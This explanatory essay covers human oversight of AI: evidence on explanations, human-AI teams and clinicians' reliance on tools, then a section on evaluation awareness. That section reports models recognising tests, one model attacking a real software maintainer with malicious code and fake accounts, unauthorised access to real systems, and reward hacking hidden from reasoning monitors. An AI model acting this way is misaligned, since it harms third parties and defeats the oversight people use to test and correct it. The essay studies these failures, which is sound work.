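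Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlights of the words in a review that had most influenced the AI or, for test questions, a short written argument.

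On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights as an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two. On beer reviews and law school questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people trust the AI more without helping them tell when it was wrong.

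Book reviews were an exception, because highlights improved accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and noticing them may have taught people to rely on it less.

Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than automatic ones. Showing people the case for both answers when the AI was unsure made them less likely to agree with it, but their final answers were no more accurate. They may have become suspicious of the AI's answer without knowing what the right one was.

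The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study of whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a serious fault. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from case details and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced it.

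The researchers also built faulty models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. The faulty models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a benefit from the heatmaps of up to about 7 points.

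These heatmaps gave the clinicians a clue that the model was wrong, because they highlighted the collarbone, which isn't used to diagnose pneumonia. Gaube and colleagues say that a clue helps only if it is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. The clue was available here, so the clinicians must have missed it or misinterpreted it. The researchers who discovered that their pneumonia model treated asthma as protective had an easier job, because they could read the rule in words and take their time thinking about it.

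Heatmaps have also added little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own. Their accuracy rose to 87.7% when they were then shown an AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Only eight of the studies in the review, about 16%, were rated as having a low risk of bias.

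*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) compared three groups of participants who received an AI's advice, one with figures on the AI's performance and two with different kinds of explanation. All three groups detected 60% to 62% of the patients who had strep throat, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule. The performance figures seem to have been as useful as the explanations, though with only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

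### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations fail because they don't help enough with this. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws its route, she only has to see whether the line crosses a wall. This works even if the AI is often wrong. But if the route does cross a wall, she still doesn't know whether there is another way through.

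The same kind of explanation may let people verify an AI's output in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, and the AI highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trustworthy encyclopaedia, those words are enough to confirm the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reader learns from the highlights what influenced the AI, but not that the reviewer later calls the film terrible.

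Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier research by whether they thought the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where they thought it did, people working with the AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's answers and confidence were enough to produce the result without explanations. Fok and Weld could see the results when they classified them, so their count is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

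An explanation can also help by exposing an obvious flaw, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom works well. A wrong diagnosis may come with a plausible explanation. A doctor who rejects a diagnosis because the AI highlighted the wrong area may also be rejecting a correct one, and she still has to make the diagnosis herself.

That last step limits how much even perfect error detection can achieve. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts images correctly only 10% of the time, but people can recognise all its mistakes from its explanations. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 82% with this AI, and someone who is right 50% of the time reaches 55%, because they still have to sort the other 90% of the images themselves.

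Large language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, which makes it more important to distinguish explanations that help people check an answer from those that only persuade them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people find it hard to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as AI systems become more advanced. If a chatbot quotes a reliable source, the user can look it up, but a description of the chatbot's reasoning alone may only make her more confident.

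Letting people ask questions may also help. Among the results Fok and Weld collected, written arguments about a long document did not help people and AI together outperform either alone. In two other experiments, people and a language model together did outperform either alone when the people could question the model about its answers. But both experiments used multiple-choice questions, and Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations often take more time and effort. An overseer with hundreds of outputs to check could use them on only a few.

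### Teams and their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper expresses each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary.

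People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform.

Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the experiment on descriptions of AI behaviour. People and AI together did better than either alone at identifying birds, which people did well by themselves,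 but not at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance.

This is a problem for oversight because organisations often adopt AI for tasks it can do better than their staff. But these experiments mostly measured average performance, whereas oversight aims to reduce harm. An overseer who overrides several correct outputs but prevents one disaster may still be worth having.

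Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that a person and an AI can fail to improve on each other for two reasons. The person may rely on the AI at the wrong times, or she may have too little to add because she makes the same mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 cases in 1,000, and an overseer working alone would also get 45 of those wrong. Even if she always knew when to trust herself, she could correct only five. An explanation could help her decide when to rely on the AI, but it would help with the other 45 only if it let her work out the right answer.

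Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. They think those results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on which answers were right.

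When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both, the combination did better (*g* = 0.30). But the second figure comes from only 24 results, and its plausible range, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the experiments compared people who received feedback with similar people who did not, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

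The figures also don't show whether the explanations caused the gains. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every answer. Both the people who saw explanations and those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone.

If explanations do work better with feedback, it may be because feedback shows people which explanations tend to accompany errors. Suppose a clinician repeatedly sees heatmaps that highlight bones and learns that most of those diagnoses were wrong. She has found a recognisable group of errors, like the group of 135 outputs in the earlier example. She is using the explanation as part of the system's track record, so this could work even if the heatmap misrepresented the model's computation, as long as the same pattern kept appearing alongside errors.

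### Explanation and correct understanding

People who think overseers need mechanistic understanding can object that most of these experiments didn't provide any. Heatmaps and automatic highlights are post hoc explanations, and Bansal and colleagues produced their highlights with a method that only approximates what the model does. The arguments for the law school questions described how a person might reason. These explanations could fail to help people even if a correct account of the model's computation would have helped.

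The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the experiments on apartment prices, where the figures shown were the model's whole computation. People who saw the simpler version of the model predicted its estimates better than the other participants did, but they were still worse than the others at correcting its biggest mistakes.

A person can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right. To spot the model's mistake, participants had to realise that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a small one-bedroom flat, which requires knowledge of flats rather than of the model. Similarly, a radiologist who could trace how a network scored a scan might discover that it had responded to a dense white patch, but she would still have to decide whether the patch was blood.

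Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's value depends less on whether it is faithful to the computation than on whether someone can use it to check the answer. A person may reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards with a different argument, which is still useful if others can verify it. They accept that faithful explanations may help people build a better mental model of a system over time, find faults or predict how it will handle new kinds of cases.

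The experiments provide little evidence about those uses. Many participants were online workers, and those in Bansal and colleagues' study spent only about 15 minutes on the task. Nobody could have given them a full causal account of a large neural network, so an expert with such an account might still catch errors that other overseers missed.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own model's figures to find its faults. They saw that it would add $350,000 for every extra bathroom, even in a one-bedroom flat, and designed their unusual flats accordingly. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. But showing participants the same figures made them worse at correcting the model's errors.

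The short warning about unusual flats did help participants. Among people who saw it, those who could see the figures did about as well as those who couldn't. The researchers suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and issue such warnings automatically. This would require examples of ordinary flats, but no knowledge of how the first model priced them. However, the second model would also flag unusual flats that the first had priced correctly, whereas the researchers could use the figures to work out which flats the first model was likely to get wrong.

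## How experts come to rely on tools they cannot inspect

Outside of experiments, professionals may use the same tool every day for years and can compare its outputs with what they already know about patients, proteins or storms.

### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe ten months spent observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and a third estimated the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. Each department had a neural network that had done well in published tests but gave no reasons for its judgements. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the tool's, and in most cases the two differed.

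The lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing the tool's marks. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, adjusted the contrast, looked at the patient's earlier scans and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. Scrolling helps because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule, a small lump that may be cancerous, ends abruptly. One radiologist who found three unexpected marks accepted two and rejected the third.

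Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI, but the radiologists never found out why the tool had marked a spot. They asked whether there was a nodule there, which they could check in several ways using the scan. To do this, they needed to understand lungs rather than how the tool worked.

The breast radiologists mostly dismissed their tool's marks. Each assessed over 100 patients a day, spending under three minutes per patient on average, and the tool kept marking calcium deposits that they had already judged harmless. They also found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to find it, and a mark with no further information did little to help them decide.

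The bone radiologists were also short of time, but their main difficulty was that they had only one X-ray and a textbook of standard images, spaced a year apart in age, to check the tool against. If it reported an age of 11 years and 8 months, they could only look at the same pictures again. The tool's published record didn't settle their disagreements with it about exact age. In that record, the tool agreed with radiologists over 95% of the time on whether a child's development was normal, but two estimates a year apart can both be normal.

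Lebovitz and colleagues disagree with a leader of AI research at the hospital, who held that users need no explanation if a tool performs well. Their study shows that good published results were not enough to make radiologists use a tool. But it cannot show which department was right, because nobody measured whether the lung patients fared better or whether the breast radiologists ignored marks that mattered.

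### What sepsis clinicians wanted to know

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction in which inflammation damages the organs. Their hospital had been using TREWS for at least six months. None of the 20 fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had.

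The clinicians didn't think understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. One emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and test the system, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. Another clinician wanted to know the motivation behind the tool, since using it meant applying its creators' judgement. The clinicians had come to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different patients, and through validation studies and colleagues' recommendations. If they disagreed with an alert, they followed their own judgement, which drew on bedside observations that the system didn't have.

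TREWS was also easy to check. At the clinicians' request, its developers made it wait for a sign of organ trouble before raising an alert, so staff could look for that sign themselves. Clinicians wanted a stronger record before acting on alerts they couldn't check because no symptoms had appeared yet. When asked what would persuade them, they mentioned evidence from trials, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

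Henry and colleagues studied only one hospital, and they warn that its staff may have been unusually receptive. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* reports that clinicians at another health system, interviewed before a sepsis alert was introduced there, did want to know which factors went into the predictions. People may ask for reasons mainly when they have no experience with a tool.

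In two years of data from five hospitals, the sepsis alert system TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that, in a study at several hospitals, patients were less likely to die of sepsis if staff confirmed their alerts within three hours than if staff did not. The study didn't assign patients to these groups at random, so other differences in their care may explain part of the benefit.

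The same article describes a sepsis model with a misleadingly good record, made by Epic, a medical records software company. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, but this fell to 63% when it was limited to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it was limited to data from before they ordered a blood culture. It had largely learned to detect the doctors' suspicions. An overseer could have discovered this without studying the network if she had known that the model's inputs reflected what doctors had already done and had asked how early its warnings came.

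### How radiologists weigh a prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers told them how the AI had performed in earlier tests and showed them its output for 50 example patients. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate.

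The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Accuracy rose when the predictions were very confident and fell when they were uncertain. Clinical history did improve the radiologists' accuracy, so they could use information that the AI, which was given only the X-ray, did not have.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a version of Bayes' theorem that allows for mistakes:

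log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds)

The own odds are the radiologist's odds that the patient has the condition before she sees the AI's prediction, and *L* is how many times more likely that prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. A perfect reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and calculates *L* given what she has already seen. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, so *b* was smaller than *d*. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had seen.

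Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1. The AI's prediction would normally multiply the odds by 4, but it rests largely on the same shadow, so it should multiply them by only 1.25, which gives a probability of 71%. If she treats the prediction as independent, she reaches 89%. Halving its weight, so that *b* is 0.5, counts as trusting the AI too little, but it still takes her to 80%, which is too high.

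Telling the radiologist more about the AI's success rate would not correct this, because she needs to know how its evidence overlaps with hers. That is modest knowledge of its inputs and typical errors, although it may be hard to acquire. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

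### A record established by experiment

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) have now published the main result of MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that Ratti and Zuchowski cited. Their paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, covers about 106,000 women. In one group, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

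The trial mainly tested whether the AI arrangement led to many more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The arrangement passed because the whole range was below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

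Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been found within two years. Finding them early may have helped the women, or it may have led to treatment for some cancers that would never have harmed them.

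Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in the trial, a drop already clear from the initial results. At the American hospital, by contrast, the breast tool added a step for every patient, which may be one reason radiologists there had so little patience with it.

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can adopt an AI system safely without knowing how its network works. The programme also doesn't need to know how each radiologist weighed the AI's marks, because the trial tested the radiologists and software together. But the results apply to the combination tested, which was one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, used by moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

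### Proteins that change shape

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. The version that Jumper and colleagues published in 2021 gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The predicted shape is usually very accurate where the score is above 90. Biologists generally disregard any part that scores below 50, and often suspect that this part of the protein has no fixed shape.

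Biologists also have to know that two halves of a protein can each score above 90 even if their predicted position relative to each other is little better than a guess. A separate score estimates the error in relative position. Biologists can learn the difference between the two scores without knowing how the network computes either one.

A high confidence score from AlphaFold is good evidence that a prediction is accurate, but it can mislead. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data and found substantial errors in about a tenth of those with the highest confidence. Chakravarty and Porter (2022) tested AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two shapes. In 94% of cases it predicted one shape and missed the other. Its confidence was often moderate or high in the regions that change, so the score was little help in identifying these proteins as unusual.

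Biologists can check AlphaFold's predictions by doing experiments. A crystallographer, who works out a protein's structure from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, can use AlphaFold's prediction as a first guess. If the guess is badly wrong, it won't fit the measurements, so the prediction is useful even to someone who doesn't trust it.

### Storms outside the record

Weather forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, and they get new results from around the world every day. They could therefore quickly build up a record of how well machine-learned weather models perform. These models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Lam and colleagues (2023) reported that one of them, GraphCast, beat the leading conventional model on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using its own machine-learned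 model operationally in February 2025 and kept its physics-based model running alongside it.

Most of an AI weather model's track record comes from ordinary weather. Sun and colleagues (2025) retrained one such model after removing all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above from its training data. The retrained model forecast everyday weather about as well as before, but underestimated Category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast some of them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a conventional model was better than AI models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

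A forecaster who expects a record heatwave therefore has reason to give the physics-based model more weight. But she can't assume that machine-learned models fail on every rare event. In October 2025, about 40 of 50 runs of Google DeepMind's hurricane model showed Hurricane Melissa reaching Category 5, which it later did. Philippe Papin, a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center, mentioned these runs in a forecast but was not yet ready to predict a Category 5 hurricane, because the storm's track was uncertain.

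### When the expert and the tool disagree

Papin could compare several models and wait for new observations, but a radiologist may have only her own opinion and the tool's. Hatherley discusses the reconciliation problem, which is how far an expert should change her judgement when a system's output conflicts with it and she cannot understand how the system produced that output. Philosophers have long debated what two people should do when they have the same evidence and similar ability but reach different conclusions.

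When an expert and a tool disagree, a reliabilist would defer to whichever is more reliable, if anyone knows which that is. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a tool on 92%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 16.4% of cases. The tool will be right in 9.2% of all cases and the radiologist in 7.2%, so deferring to the tool gives the right answer in only 56% of their disagreements. If she knows nothing else, deferring is still the better choice.

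But she could also ask a second radiologist to settle every disagreement. If the second radiologist were also right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 92% to 97.6%. The real gain would be smaller, because all three would tend to make mistakes on the same cases. A disagreement is still a useful sign that a case needs another look, even though neither side has given a reason.

Deferring to the more reliable party also ignores differences between cases. The AI that Agarwal and colleagues tested was more accurate on average than most radiologists, but a radiologist who knows the patient's history may have good reason to overrule it. She also may not know whether she is one of the 22% who were more accurate than the AI. Wrongly deferring to the AI may not be as harmful as wrongly overruling it, or may be more so. One breast radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that the tool's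 failure to mark a worrying area could not justify cancelling a biopsy.

*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that clinicians should be able to understand how a model reached its recommendation, so that they can decide whether to change their own judgement. The lung radiologists managed without that understanding because they could re-examine the scan. The argument applies better to the bone radiologists, who wondered whether their tool was relying on the wrist bones and said they might disagree with it if so. Their hospital hadn't installed the available software that could highlight the most influential parts of the X-ray. That software might have answered their question, but the experiments on heatmaps give little reason to expect it would have made them more accurate.

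Another solution is to prevent the disagreement. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes a proposal by the physician Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, to separate the work of AI systems and radiologists. This would spare radiologists a task they do badly. It would also remove the warning that disagreement provides, unless the hospital had both the AI and the radiologists read a sample of the same cases.

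### What happens to the expert's own knowledge

These professionals seldom relied on a tool's record alone. The lung radiologists could tell a nodule from a blood vessel, the sepsis clinicians examined the patient, and the crystallographers had their own measurements. The MASAI screening programme could rely more on a record, but even there a radiologist read every scan. If long use of AI weakens experts' own knowledge, they may lose their main way of catching a tool's mistakes.

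*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI that detects polyps, but the doctors continued to do some procedures without it. In these unassisted procedures, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggested that constant exposure to such tools can make doctors less motivated and less focused.

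The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study didn't assign patients or doctors at random, and the patients may have changed between the two periods. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI, which is also lower than their rate before they had AI. The AI may have only partly made up for the skill they had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the apparent loss of skill isn't real. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggests that earlier trials that found a benefit from AI may have compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined from using AI.

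AI may also help people learn a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors. A beginner might learn what a polyp looks like from the AI's marks, while an experienced doctor might start to search less carefully.

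It may also matter whether doctors judge a case before they see the tool's answer. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had to reach their own conclusion first, so they practised on every patient. A colonoscopy tool, however, marks polyps while the doctor is still looking for them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular work without AI, much as pilots must practise flying without the autopilot. Hospitals could record how well doctors do in those sessions to see whether their unaided skill is declining.

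## Systems that can tell when they are being tested

A bleed detector gives a scan the same score in an audit as on a night shift. A large language model may be less consistent, because it can often recognise a test from its setup and may then behave differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. A good record in tests may therefore show only how a model behaves in tests.

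### Why more tests may not help

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of the tasks it takes to be real, and never in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fraction *a* of its tests, the share of tests it fails will be, on average:

(1 − *a*) × *q*

A model that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, will fail about one test in 1,000 if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises all of them, it will pass every test, whether it misbehaves in 1% of real tasks or 50%. More tests of the same kind would not help evaluators distinguish these two cases.

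Only tests that the model did not recognise as tests count towards *n* in the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% if the model recognised none of them. If it recognised 2,700, only 300 count and the limit is 1%. Evaluators usually can't make this correction because they don't know which tests the model recognised.

A hospital can check whether its bleed detector works with a new scanner by testing it on scans from that machine. Evaluating a model that can recognise tests is harder, because a new test helps only if the model cannot distinguish it from real use. Such tests are sometimes possible with simpler systems. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without examining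 the software. But that software looked for a few fixed signs of a test, whereas a language model can pick up on anything in the text it reads, such as an implausibly tidy story.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore distinguishes two kinds of awareness. A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves better than usual, as it may when it concludes that someone is testing its alignment (whether it acts as intended and respects its limits).

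### One model, two very different scores

Evaluation awareness was already common in 2025, when *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. In 2026, according to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

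GPT-6 Astra's scores on two tests show how hard it can be to interpret a record of a system's behaviour. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's test of similar behaviour, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

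The tests used different scenarios, so both results may be correct. Astra also wrote in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently if it had taken them to be real. A customer who saw only one of these scores could not have guessed the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

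### When the test was real

In July 2026, UK AISI tested several models' hacking ability by asking each to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for its own model, Claude Mythos 5, at 9 of 43 runs.

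In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic had found a similar problem in tests built by one of its partners. The testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set containing the fourth, which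 dated from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic's records had therefore contained serious failures for months without anyone noticing.

AISI then tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue with a simulated internet.

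After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But after 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An overseer who tested the model only by asking it questions would have seen a good record of answers and learned little about what it would do in a long task.

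### Clean scores for different reasons

To find out how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. When a model did not go through with an attack, they recorded the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
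| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties. It might attack more often where attacking is easier, so its clean record is weaker evidence of restraint than Opus 5.5's.

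A different weakness of Opus 5.5's score is that the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less than Mythos 5, also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have become better behaved, or just better at recognising tests. Running the same scenarios more times would not show which explanation is right, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about it.

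Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that everything around it was simulated, partly because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking a real person. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the evidence from a passed test much more than from a failed one.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can search it for signs that a model has recognised a test. AISI's researchers say they could not have understood the incident at all without this written reasoning, but they also found that it could be misleading.

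Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to reach the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A monitor that reads such reasoning may accept the excuse. According to AISI, this is why Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in the earlier incident.

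Written reasoning can also leave out what an overseer most wants to know. Models mentioned possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model.

Training can make these omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good grade without properly doing the task. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

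Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If shortcuts rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80. Anyone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model was improving, although the unmentioned ones had risen from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grading excluded the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention fewer of its shortcuts. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

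### Turning activations into text

If a model can recognise a test without writing so, evaluators have reason to look for signs of recognition inside it. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is one way to do this. It consists of two language models, and it works as follows:

1. While the model under investigation processes a text, the researchers copy one activation, the list of numbers the model holds at a particular layer and point in the text.
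2. The first language model, called the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. The second, called the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.
4. The researchers measure how far the rebuilt list is from the original, and adjust both language models to make the difference smaller.

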